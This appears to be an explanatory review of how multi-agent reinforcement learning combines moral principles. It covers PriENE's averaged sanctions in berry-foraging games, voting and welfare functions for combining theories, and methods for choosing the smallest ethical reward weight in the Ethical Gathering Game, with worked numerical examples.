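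The effect worked in only one direction, since the program that considered only the food bank still did best for the food bank. *Meal* also uses a single program to make recommendations, not a society of agents that learn side by side. It shows that adding a second aim can improve results on the first, but not that this happened in the berry game.

### What the experiment leaves out

Chance in training may be the most serious problem. The 1,000 episodes show how much a trained society's results vary between episodes, but Woodgate and Ajmeri do not report whether they trained each kind of society more than once. If the five societies differed only by luck in training, PriENE would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of coming out ahead in all three comparisons that Woodgate and Ajmeri highlight.

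Such luck can have a large effect. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Richard Willis and colleagues trained agents from five different starting points in a version of Harvest, the game in which apples can run out. At one setting, the total reward averaged 208 with a standard deviation of 231. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The same test would suit PriENE, with the mixed society as the reference and the four other societies as the groups.

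The simulations also included no society that followed only two of the three sanctioned principles, so the results don't show which principles the mix needs. Egalitarianism and utilitarianism may produce the whole effect, with maximin adding nothing. That would be unsurprising, since maximin on its own did little for the worst-fed. Simulating three more societies, each with one principle removed, would answer this.

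Even those societies would not separate the effect of mixing from the effect of smaller sanctions. In the four-agent example, the richest PriENE agent earns 0.03 less for feeding the poorest than for picking another berry. An egalitarian agent whose sanctions were a third as large, at 0.13 instead of 0.4, would face exactly the same difference:

$$(0.5 + 0.13) - (0.8 - 0.13) \approx -0.03$$

The egalitarian society in the experiment was fair but ate little, perhaps because its sanctions were too strong. With weaker sanctions, it might have matched PriENE in both fairness and food eaten. To test every principle properly, Woodgate and Ajmeri would have to try several sanction sizes for each single-principle society and compare PriENE with the best version of each.

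They did try several values for other settings, such as the learning rate and network size, and chose most of these by "test performance", but they do not say which society's. If it was PriENE's, the choice would have favoured the mix.

They also do not report how often the agents threw berries. They infer from PriENE's high total and long episodes that its agents learned prosocial behaviour and do not give food away when they need it. Averages for a whole society cannot show this, because agents might reach the same totals by leaving berries for others to find or by getting in each other's way less. Woodgate and colleagues counted throwing norms in the RAWL·E study, and doing the same here would test the claim directly.

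The experiment combines the three principles' sanctions only by taking their mean, which gives each equal weight. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two other rules, giving a negative sanction if any principle does and taking a majority vote, but they tested neither, so their results are evidence only about the mean.

### Has anyone followed it up?

There appears to be no full-length paper on PriENE and no independent replication yet. The University of Bristol's record of Woodgate and Ajmeri's paper lists two citations. A later paper by Woodgate, Ajmeri and two colleagues, listed in the COIN Workshop's *Papers Accepted for Presentation*, is about transparency and explainability in multi-agent systems. The *CV of Jessica Woodgate* dates her doctorate from November 2022 to May 2027, so a thesis with fuller results may follow.

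The most useful next step would be to retrain each of the five societies from several random starting points, using the public code, to see whether PriENE's advantages were due to chance.

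## In what other ways can principles be combined?

PriENE's agents average their principles' verdicts, but a designer could combine the same verdicts differently, and the choice can reverse what an agent learns. Take again the four agents that hold 6, 3, 2 and 1 berries. Each act brings three sanctions, one each for utilitarianism, maximin and egalitarianism. The table applies five combination rules to them:

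- The mean is PriENE's own rule.
- The veto gives −0.4 if any verdict is negative. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention this rule but do not specify what happens otherwise, so the table assumes that the agent then takes the mean.
- The most common verdict wins under the majority rule.
- The weighted sum gives utilitarianism half the weight and the other two a quarter each.
- The priority rule takes the first verdict that is not zero, in the order maximin, egalitarianism, utilitarianism.

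| Act | Verdicts | Mean | Veto | Majority | Weighted sum | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poorest picks a berry | +, +, + | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The richest throws a berry to the poorest | 0, +, + | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The second-richest throws a berry to the poorest | 0, +, 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The richest picks another berry | +, 0, − | 0 | −0.40 | tie | 0.10 | −0.40 |
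| What the richest gains by throwing instead of picking | | −0.03 | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.50 |

The last row adds the ordinary rewards of 0.5 for throwing and 0.8 for picking, with the tie counted as zero. On immediate rewards alone, the richest agent should share under three of the rules and keep picking under the other two.

### One objection or a majority?

A veto assumes that no gain can make up for a loss by any principle's standard. It requires agreement on what counts as a loss, but no weights or common scale. If one principle often registers a loss, it can end up determining most decisions. This could easily happen in the berry games, because agents get hungrier as they act. If the comparison includes that hunger, the richest agent's gift slightly lowers total well-being, so the utilitarian verdict turns negative and the veto penalises the gift. The agent then earns 0.1 for feeding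 the poorest and 0.4 for picking another berry, so its advantage of 0.37 from sharing becomes a disadvantage of 0.30.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose a milder veto for human voters. A minority's power to block an option depends on how much approval that option has, so the rule is a compromise between protecting minorities and following simple majority support.

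The majority rule gives every principle one vote, regardless of how strongly an act affects that principle's score. The choice of principles therefore implicitly sets their weights, and a designer who added a second version of utilitarianism would double its influence. With three principles, a tie occurs only when one verdict is positive, one is zero and one is negative, as happens when the richest agent picks another berry. If the designer broke that tie in favour of the positive verdict, the agent would lose 0.30 by sharing. If the designer broke it in favour of the negative verdict, the agent would gain 0.50 by sharing.

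Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, tested similar rules, although their agents combine people's values, such as privacy and pleasure, rather than moral principles. Each agent is a phone app that decides who may see its user's location, which also reveals where the user's companions are. For every option, the app adds up the weighted shortfalls from the best available level of each value, which gives *S*, and notes the largest single shortfall, *R*. It then picks the option with the lowest

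$$Q = k\,\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}} + (1-k)\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Users set the weights on their values, and *k* sets the balance between the total and the worst case. Ajmeri and colleagues based 580 simulated users on a survey of 58 students and ran each society three times for 2,000 steps. Their fairness score is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst accumulated experience.

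| Rule | Average experience | Worst experience | Best experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 3.071 | 0.279 |
| Only the phone's owner counts | 1.226 | −1.138 | 3.013 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 3.069 | 0.218 |
| Most common choice | 1.276 | −1.154 | 3.075 | 0.241 |

The most restrictive rule is the closest to a veto, and it did worst for the worst-off, presumably because people who wanted to share their location were overruled whenever anyone objected. The majority rule's average was close to Elessar's, but it left the worst-off with about twice the loss. In a society where most users cared little about privacy, the majority rule had a slightly higher average than Elessar, 1.387 against 1.383.

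Elessar had an advantage, since *Q* penalises almost the same things that the experiment measured. Elessar also protects single values rather than people. In one worked example, the student Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Harold has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly, and the app, with *k* at 0.5, shares it only with Frank's mother. The largest single shortfall is then 2, whereas sharing it with everyone would leave a shortfall of 4 in Harold's privacy. But Frank's three shortfalls of 2, 2 and 1 add up to 5, so the app would share the location with everyone if *R* compared each person's total instead.

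### When no weights reach the compromise

A weighted sum lets a large gain by one principle's standard make up for a loss by another's, so it needs a common scale. PriENE creates one by using only the sign of each gain or loss, which treats them all as the same size. If the sum uses the actual sizes, the result depends on the units. Suppose the richest agent throws a berry. The total is then 12, the minimum 2 and the summed distance from the average 4, so the score is 12 + 2 − 4 = 10. If the agent picks another berry instead, the score is 13 + 1 − 7.5 = 6.5. But if the designer counts the total in tenths of a berry and leaves the other two measures alone, picking scores higher than throwing, by 123.5 to 118.

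Even on a common scale, equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that learns from two virtues in two-player games. It gets up to 1 point for equal payoffs and 1 point for cooperating, which stands for kindness, and each virtue has a weight of one half. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1, which scores 0.4 for equality. The mixed agent's rewards are therefore:

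| Opponent's move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Defects | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.5 |

The mixed agent gets a higher reward for cooperating, whatever its opponent does. After 10,000 rounds of training, it behaved almost exactly like an agent with kindness alone in this game and two others, and selfish opponents exploited it in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with equality alone learned to protect itself by defecting against selfish opponents. But in half of its runs against another such agent, both players ended up defecting, because two players who both get 2 are as equal as two who both get 3.

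The mixture therefore fixed a weakness of equality but lost the protection that equality gave against defectors. Based on immediate rewards alone, equality would need a weight above 0.625 for the agent to gain a higher reward by defecting against a defector than by cooperating. Tennant and colleagues found that only very high weights on equality made the agent more defensive.

Some compromises are out of reach for any weights. Suppose that two principles score three policies:

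| Policy | First principle | Second principle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16 |

In a simple example, policy A scores 10 on the first principle and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If an agent adds the scores with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, A totals 10*w*, B totals 10(1 − *w*) and C totals 4. A or B always totals at least 5, so the agent never chooses C, the only policy that scores above zero on both principles. If C scored 6 on both, the agent would choose it for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that multiplies the scores chooses C in either case, because A and B each get 0.

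An agent that alternates between A and B gives each principle 5 on average, which beats C if only long-run averages count. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a study of fairness between users, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) reject such policies because they are unfair in every episode. The same reason applies to the berry games, where an agent that starves in one episode is not helped by having plenty of berries in the next.

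Fairness within an episode makes learning harder, because the best action depends on what has already happened. Fan and colleagues compare it to shopping for a household whose members like different desserts, where the shopper has to remember who got their favourite last time. Their algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each user and adds that user's rewards so far before it picks an action. In two simulated environments, the algorithm clearly outperformed the best weighted sum, as measured by the product of the users' rewards.

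### A strict order of priority

Under a strict order, no gain on a lower principle can outweigh any loss on a higher one. This needs no common scale, but someone has to choose the order, and the other principles count only when options tie on the top one. If utilitarianism came first in the berry example and maximin second, the richest agent would lose 0.30 by sharing instead of gaining 0.50.

The lower principles matter more when the top one ties more often. PriENE's signs are often zero, so the second and third principles would often decide. Exact scores would rarely tie, so the top principle would decide almost everything.

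*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al., 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and lets designers rank the norms. An algorithm chooses the weight of each objective, which designers previously had to find by trial and error. The algorithm comes with formal guarantees on minimising norm violations.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) argues that a fixed order of principles is too rigid. It draws on metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies the structure of morality and other systems of standards. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way. The child's welfare matters more than the promise here, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare, and a fixed order cannot allow for both.

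### Voting when nobody knows which theory is right

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is correct can give each one a credence, or degree of belief, with the credences adding up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply this idea from moral philosophy to learning agents. The simplest version is a weighted sum with the credences as weights. The weights then have a meaning, but the theories still lack a common scale, because nobody knows how many deaths counted by a utilitarian equal one broken rule. To make each theory's influence depend only on its credence, Ecoffet and Lehman test two voting systems.

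In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes for the whole episode and learns to spend it for or against particular acts. The agent does whatever has the most votes after weighting by credence. In variance voting, the program calculates the votes, so theories cannot vote tactically. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest score *V*:

$$V(a) = \sum_{i} c_i \times \frac{q_i(a)-m_i}{d_i}$$

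Here *c*ᵢ is the credence of theory *i*, *q*ᵢ(*a*) is its estimate of how good act *a* is in the long run, and *m*ᵢ is its average estimate over the available acts. The spread *d*ᵢ comes from averaging the variance of these estimates over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where its estimates differ more between acts. A theory that rates all acts equally has no effect.

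Ecoffet and Lehman tested both systems on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit *X* people. The scores come from utilitarianism and from deontology, which judges acts by rules and here counts only harms that the agent causes:

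| Act | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose it, because the theory with slightly more credence spent its whole voting budget on its preferred option. Under variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley whenever the two credences were fairly close, because diverting then scored highest. With *X* at 10, equal credences and this as the only decision, diverting scores +0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27.

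If the three principles have equal credence and hunger doesn't count, the same calculation for the berries scores the richest agent's options at 0.66 for throwing a berry to the poorest agent, −0.15 for picking another and −0.51 for walking about. These scores stay the same if the designer counts the total in tenths of a berry.

Variance voting also has a flaw, because an option that neither theory favours can change the result. For example, an agent can divert a trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. With equal credences and a single decision, the two theories' votes cancel out. If the agent can also press a button that causes a disaster, utilitarianism scores that option at −300 and deontology at −10. This widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the utilitarian vote for diverting over doing nothing shrinks to 0.06, while the deontological vote for doing nothing is 0.22,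 so the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman observed this effect in their trained agents.

They trace the problem to Arrow's theorem, which shows that any voting rule without an element of chance must sometimes choose an act that all voters consider worse than another, let irrelevant options affect the outcome, or make one voter a dictator. Their experiments involved only one agent on a small grid, so they do not show how either system would work in a society. Nash voting also often failed to settle on stable behaviour.

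A lottery can also decide which principle chooses the action. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives each of *N* agents a 1/*N* share of the probability, which goes to that agent's favourite option. With three principles in place of the agents, the richest agent would feed the poorest with probability 2/3 and pick another berry with probability 1/3. The method needs no common scale, and no principle can dominate. But it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Caiata and colleagues accept this because they hold that getting a good second choice doesn't make up for having no say.

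### Between the total and the minimum

Instead of combining verdicts, a designer can choose a single function of everyone's well-being that lies between two principles. The best-known family is the power mean:

$$f(\mathbf{x},p)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as a utilitarian would if the number of agents is fixed. As *p* falls, low values count for more. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which is the *N*th root of the product of all the values. As *p* goes to minus infinity, only the minimum counts, as in maximin.

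Another way to combine principles is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the agents from poorest to richest and adds up their well-being using weights that stay the same or decrease as agents get richer. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the poorest agent gives maximin. Sen's formula, the mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index, is one such function. For four agents, its weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

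| Berries | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 (Nash) | *p* = −1 | Minimum | Sen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2, 1 (starting point) | 3.00 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5, 3, 2, 2 (the richest throws to the poorest) | 3.00 | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2 | 2.38 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 (the second-richest throws to the poorest) | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 7, 3, 2, 1 (the richest picks another) | 3.25 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 1 | 2.06 |

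At *p* = 1, it is best for the richest agent to pick another berry, but at *p* = 0 it is better to share, with the switch at about *p* = 0.51. The second-richest agent's gift, which PriENE's egalitarian formula does not reward, raises every score except the average. This illustrates the Pigou-Dalton principle, which requires welfare to rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one without reversing the gap between them. Power means satisfy this principle for every finite *p* below 1.

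Power means also avoid levelling down, because a power mean never rises when one agent loses and no one gains. Strict egalitarianism is therefore not part of this family. Economists call the minimum "egalitarian welfare", though it corresponds to maximin rather than strict egalitarianism.

Most of these functions require well-being to be comparable between agents, which the berry games ensure by measuring it in days left to live. Nash welfare ranks outcomes the same way even if each agent's well-being is measured in different units, because changing one agent's units multiplies every outcome's score by the same factor. But the score is the product of all agents' well-being, so every outcome that leaves one agent with nothing scores zero, regardless of how the others fare.

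Someone still has to choose *p*, and small changes in it can lead to very different policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) offers decision-makers a small set of policies that covers the range from maximin to utilitarianism. The algorithm finds the best policy for a very low *p*, then searches for the highest *p* at which that policy still scores within a chosen fraction of the best possible score. It adds a new policy there and repeats the search until *p* reaches 1.

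Kim, Moondra and colleagues tried this on three problems, with at most ten policies each. In a simulated disaster with 12 groups of neighbourhoods, one policy achieved at least 71 per cent of the best score at every *p* they checked, two achieved 90 per cent, and four achieved 99.8 per cent. Four policies picked at random reached only 61 per cent. In a model of an Indian maternal health programme, where staff can phone only some of the mothers each week, two policies reached 98 per cent. In the third problem, a taxi that serves four routes, using more policies did not always raise the score. Three policies reached 97 per cent but eight reached only 87 per cent, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training.

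With a set like this, the designers of a berry game could show how each *p* affects the poorest and richest agents before anyone chooses a value, though the set wouldn't determine which *p* is right.

### Does a mixture keep the justification of its parts?

Woodgate argues that principles make an agent's choices easier to justify, because people can point to the reasons behind them. Combining principles weakens this advantage. When only immediate rewards count, a rich PriENE agent picks another berry rather than feed the poorest because the total reward for picking is 0.03 higher, and nothing in Mill or Rawls justifies deciding by that margin. The trolley compromise has a similar problem, because diverting the trolley is second-best on both theories. A convinced utilitarian and a convinced deontologist would both call it wrong.

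Knoks and Slavkovik raise a related objection to rewards that blend morality with self-interest. In a 2019 experiment, Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The rewards behind its supposedly ethical policy mixed a penalty for eating ghosts with points for ordinary play, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. The objection also applies to PriENE, whose agents learn from the sum of their foraging rewards and sanctions. Woodgate and Ajmeri might answer that egoism is one of their principles, but Knoks and Slavkovik treat self-interest as a separate standard that can conflict with morality.

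Pluralists reply that mixing principles is no great loss, because single principles have many difficulties of their own. They can also distinguish a reason from an overall verdict. If you break a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a child, the promise still counted as a reason, which explains why you owe your friend an apology. Utilitarianism and maximin could likewise each supply reasons, and a sound judgement would weigh them.

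This is a good defence of using several principles but a poor one of PriENE's average. Reasons carry different weight in different situations, as the promise example shows, while the average always gives each principle a weight of one third. Moral uncertainty doesn't justify the average either, unless the designer considers the three principles equally likely to be true, which Woodgate and Ajmeri don't argue. The defence works better for designs that keep the verdicts separate until the agent acts, because one can then see which reasons counted for and against an action.

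The combination rule also needs its own justification. Caiata and colleagues prove that several notions of fairness are incompatible, so choosing between them is a moral decision that can't be settled by mathematics alone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns systems that serve people with different values, makes the same point about equal weights, maximin and random choice. It suggests that in high-stakes settings the people affected or a responsible institution may need to approve the rule. The designers of a berry game don't need such approval, but they could train the same society under several rules and report where the results differ.

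## How much weight must an ethical aim have against self-interest?

RAWL·E and PriENE use a fixed sanction of 0.4, and whether it outweighs an agent's self-interest depends on the other rewards in the game. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead multiply an ethical reward by a number, the ethical weight, and calculate the smallest weight at which a self-interested agent does best by behaving ethically. In their Ethical Gathering Game, that weight is between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on the size of a shared donation box. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough weight always exists, but the proof takes the ethical reward as given.

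### Two foragers and a donation box

Two agents move around a grid of 4 by 3 squares, three of which grow apples. When both step onto the same apple at once, the more efficient agent gets it, so the other often has too few apples. At each step, an agent can put one apple into the donation box or take one out. Both agents stay on the grid until the end of the game, and an agent survives if it has at least 10 apples at that point.

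Each agent's reward has an individual part, a normative part that punishes wrongdoing and an evaluative part that rewards praiseworthy acts:

| Part | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 |
| Individual | Picking an apple | +1 |
| Individual | Donating an apple | −1 |
| Normative | Taking from the box with 10 apples or more | −1 |
| Evaluative | Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | +0.7 |

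With *w* for the ethical weight, the agent learns from the sum

$$r = r_{\text{individual}} + w\,(r_{\text{normative}} + r_{\text{evaluative}})$$

### When does it pay to donate?

Suppose both agents have more than 10 apples, the box is partly full and no apples are near. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the immediate payoffs for this situation, which are the same whatever the other agent does:

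| Act | Payoff | If *w* = 1 | If *w* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate an apple | 0.7*w* − 1 | −0.30 | +0.82 |
| Take an apple from the box | −*w* | −1.00 | −2.60 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Donating beats doing nothing only if 0.7*w* − 1 is above 0, so *w* must be above 1.43. At a weight of 1, the agent keeps its surplus even though it would earn an ethical reward for giving it away.

The calculated weights are higher than 1.43, presumably because agents also consider later rewards. In this game, a reward one step later counts for 80 per cent as much. Suppose an agent with 11 apples stands next to another apple. It can donate and then pick, or pick and then donate. Both orders leave it in the same position, but the second act is discounted, so the agent donates first only if donating is worth more than picking. That requires 0.7*w* − 1 > 1, or *w* above 2.86. None of the published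 weights is that high, so under the printed rules an agent would sometimes donate a step late.

The weight means little apart from the rewards it multiplies. At a weight of 2.6, a donation brings 1.82 in ethical reward against a loss of 1. Halving both ethical rewards and doubling the weight to 5.2 would change nothing.

### Finding the smallest weight

For a box that holds five apples, the calculation had three steps:

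1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed the target, meaning the behaviour they wanted the two agents to learn. They had one agent stand still and worked out the other's best policy if ethical reward comes strictly first and individual reward only breaks ties. They then swapped the roles and put the two policies together.
2. They held one agent to its target policy and found the smallest weight at which the other had no reason to depart from its own. The less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one 1.6.
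3. They gave both agents the larger weight, 2.6.

Step 2 compares what an agent gains by being selfish with what it loses in ethical reward. Write *V*₀ for its long-run individual reward, *V*ₑ for its long-run ethical reward, π\* for the target policy and π for a policy that earns less ethical reward. The target is better than π if

$$w > \frac{V_0(\pi)-V_0(\pi^*)}{V_e(\pi^*)-V_e(\pi)}$$

If hoarding brought an agent 5 more points of individual reward and 2.5 fewer points of ethical reward, the weight would have to be above 2. The program needs to check only the policies that are best at some weight, because the agent would have no reason to choose any other.

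Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expected the less efficient agent to need the higher weight. They gave both agents the same weight because they thought it unfair to reward one more than the other for behaving ethically, although separate weights would have led to the same behaviour. The method gave a weight of 2.2 for a box that holds 1 apple and 1.9 for a box that holds 15, but the weight does not rise or fall steadily with the size of the box, and the researchers do not explain why.

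The goal is to find the smallest weight for the ethical aim, because a very large one could make agents disregard their individual aims. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the purpose as interfering with the agent's learning as little as possible.

### What does the guarantee require?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the ethical aim to take priority, so it doesn't matter for their purpose that weighted sums can miss compromises between two aims. A large enough ethical weight achieves this priority. Every unethical policy earns less ethical reward than the target policy, so raising the weight eventually makes the unethical policy the worse choice. Their proof relies on the game having a finite number of deterministic policies, which means that the highest weight any unethical policy requires is enough for all of them.

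The guarantee has several conditions:

- Each agent must have a policy that scores as high as possible on both the normative and the evaluative part, whatever the others do. Among such policies, one must also be the best for the agent itself, again whatever the others do.
- A weight that keeps an agent ethical when the others behave well must also be enough when they do not. The calculation needs this condition, though the existence of a sufficient weight does not. It suits aims that a few agents can achieve alone, such as saving a child from drowning in a shallow pond, where one passer-by is enough. If a rescue took three people, one person's help might be worthless unless two others joined in.
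- The agents must see the whole state of the game, and their learning algorithm must actually find the best policy.

### Everyone survives, but many apples stay in the box

The agents trained for 60,000 episodes and then played 50 test games of 400 steps with each box. In a comparison game, they learned only from their individual rewards. The table gives the average number of apples at the end, with the two agents' averages added together in the column for apples in hand.

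| Game | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | In hand | In the box | Both survived | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 27.0 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The less efficient agent ended up with too few apples in 60 per cent of games without ethical rewards, but both agents survived every game with them. Even the smallest box was enough for this, because apples passed through it one at a time. In one game with that box, the efficient agent donated apples between steps 121 and 190, and the other took them out between steps 122 and 183. Once both agents had enough, the box stayed full and they went on picking for themselves.

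The Gini index, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues correct for the small number of agents, falls as the box gets larger. But the number of apples the agents hold also falls, from 43 to 27 with the largest box. The agents gather nearly as many apples as before, but about 15 of them stay in the box. An agent with 10 or more apples is penalized for taking apples out, so at that point the apples in the box help nobody.

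The largest box leaves the efficient agent with 12.9 fewer apples than the smallest box does, and the less efficient agent with 3.1 fewer. Inequality drops from 0.28 to 0.08, but both agents are worse off. This is levelling down, at least if apples beyond the tenth have any value, and the individual reward does give a point for every apple an agent picks. The smallest box is the best of the three, judged by survival and by what the agents have left.

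Luck in the test games cannot explain such a large contrast with the comparison game. But a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent could still plausibly produce 50 successes out of 50, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not report training each pair of agents more than once.

### Could the agents set the priority themselves?

Agents could also keep the two rewards separate and always put the ethical one first, instead of learning from a weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this with the five-apple box. Both agents always survived and the box filled up, but the efficient agent had about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. The researchers attribute this loss to the algorithm, which works for a single agent but may reach a poorer solution when another agent is also learning. When the agents put their individual reward first, they ignored the box and only the efficient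 agent survived.

This result does not show that weights are better than priorities in general, since the target behaviour itself comes from a strict priority. Weights are useful in practice because a designer who controls the game but not the agents cannot make the agents put ethics first, but can set a weight large enough to make ethical behaviour the best choice for any agent that maximises its reward. This assumes that the agents accept the rewards the designer sets. An agent that already has its own aims might have no reason to care about an extra 1.82 points for donating.

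### Five agents and deep learning

The exact method works only in small games. Even after Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reduced the apple counts to a few categories, such as "not enough" and "surplus", their two-agent game had 18,432 states. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) instead uses deep learning to handle a 16-by-32 grid with five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent needs 15 apples and sees only the 9-by-9 area around it.

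They trained one society with a weight of 10 to serve as the target, and another with a weight of 0. For each agent, they then calculated the weight at which the two outcomes are worth the same. One of the efficient agents had an individual return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33 in the target society, compared with −125.33 and −0.28 in the selfish one. The formula gives

$$w = \frac{-125.33-(-164.65)}{15.33-(-0.28)} \approx 2.52$$

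They added a small margin and retrained the society at a weight of 2.6. All five agents survived in every test game, which never happened at a weight of 0. In 1,000 games, no agent took an apple it did not need. An earlier workshop paper by Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), also includes a game with three agents on half the grid, where a weight of 2.8 gave the same survival rates.

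The efficient agents determine how much weight the ethical aim needs in these games, whereas the less efficient agent determined it in the two-agent game. The calculations compare different things. The original tests whether one agent would cheat while the other behaves ethically. The newer one compares an ethical society with a selfish one, and the inefficient agents are better off in the ethical one anyway. Only retraining the society shows whether an agent would live off the others' donations without giving anything back.

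The weight of 2.6 may also be well above the minimum. The society that learned at 2.6 behaved as ethically as the target but gave up less individual reward. If the formula used that society's returns instead of the target's, the two efficient agents would need weights of only 1.48 and 0.78. The method stops at the first weight that works, so it never tries a lower one.

A binary search avoids this problem. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025), train a society at the midpoint of a range of weights and check whether its total ethical return is within 4 points of the target's. If it is, they search the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. They tested this on two games with more than 10⁶⁴ states each. In both, five agents need 40 apples each and share a box that holds 15.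 Efficient agents pick an apple in 85 per cent of their attempts, and inefficient ones in 15 per cent.

In the game with two efficient agents, the search started from a range of 0 to 10. Weights of 5 and 2.5 passed the test, while 1.25, 1.88, 2.19 and 2.34 failed, so the method settled on 2.5. To check the result, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents with a different algorithm, in which each agent learns independently:

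| | Two of five agents efficient | Four of five agents efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| All survived, without ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| All survived, with ethical reward | 100% | 98% |
| Individual return of efficient agents: target | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Individual return of efficient agents: learned | 26.7 | 19.9 |
| Individual return of inefficient agents: target | −7.8 | −7.9 |
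| Individual return of inefficient agents: learned | −9.8 | −18.1 |

Survival improved greatly in both games, and it improved most where few agents could feed themselves. But in the game with only one inefficient agent, that agent did much worse than in the target society. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others. Their test cannot detect this loss because it measures only the sum of all agents' ethical returns, and here the learned total of 29.3 is almost the same as the target's 29.1.

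The search also supports using a small weight. At weights of 5 or more, the agents' individual returns fell and their ethical returns hardly rose. However, finding the weight takes a lot of computation, since each game required seven training runs.

Moving to deep learning also gives up the formal guarantee, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge, because the algorithms may not find the best policy. This makes it more important to check the worst episodes as well as the averages. Singh and colleagues, who name an earlier version of the weighting method as the work closest to theirs, compared two kinds of agents with similar average scores in their creature-killing task. In their worst tenth of episodes, agents with a weighted reward committed 2.2 violations on average, compared with 1.04 for agents with a per-episode limit.

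### Is the ethical reward itself right?

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, divide the problem into two steps. A designer first formalises a moral value and then builds an environment in which agents learn to follow it. The guarantee covers only the second step. In the 2023 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that agents would pursue a malicious designer's reward as if it were morally good, and they want an ethics expert to oversee any real use.

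An agent with 11 apples earns a reward of 0.7 for a donation whether or not anyone needs it, which is why so many apples end up in the largest box. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a kind of moral assessment based on whether someone responds to the right features of a situation. On this view, donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is a fitting response, but donating to look good is not. The foragers donate in response to their own surplus and the space in the box, not another agent's hunger. A reward for donating only while someone has fewer than 10 apples would fit the value of beneficence better.

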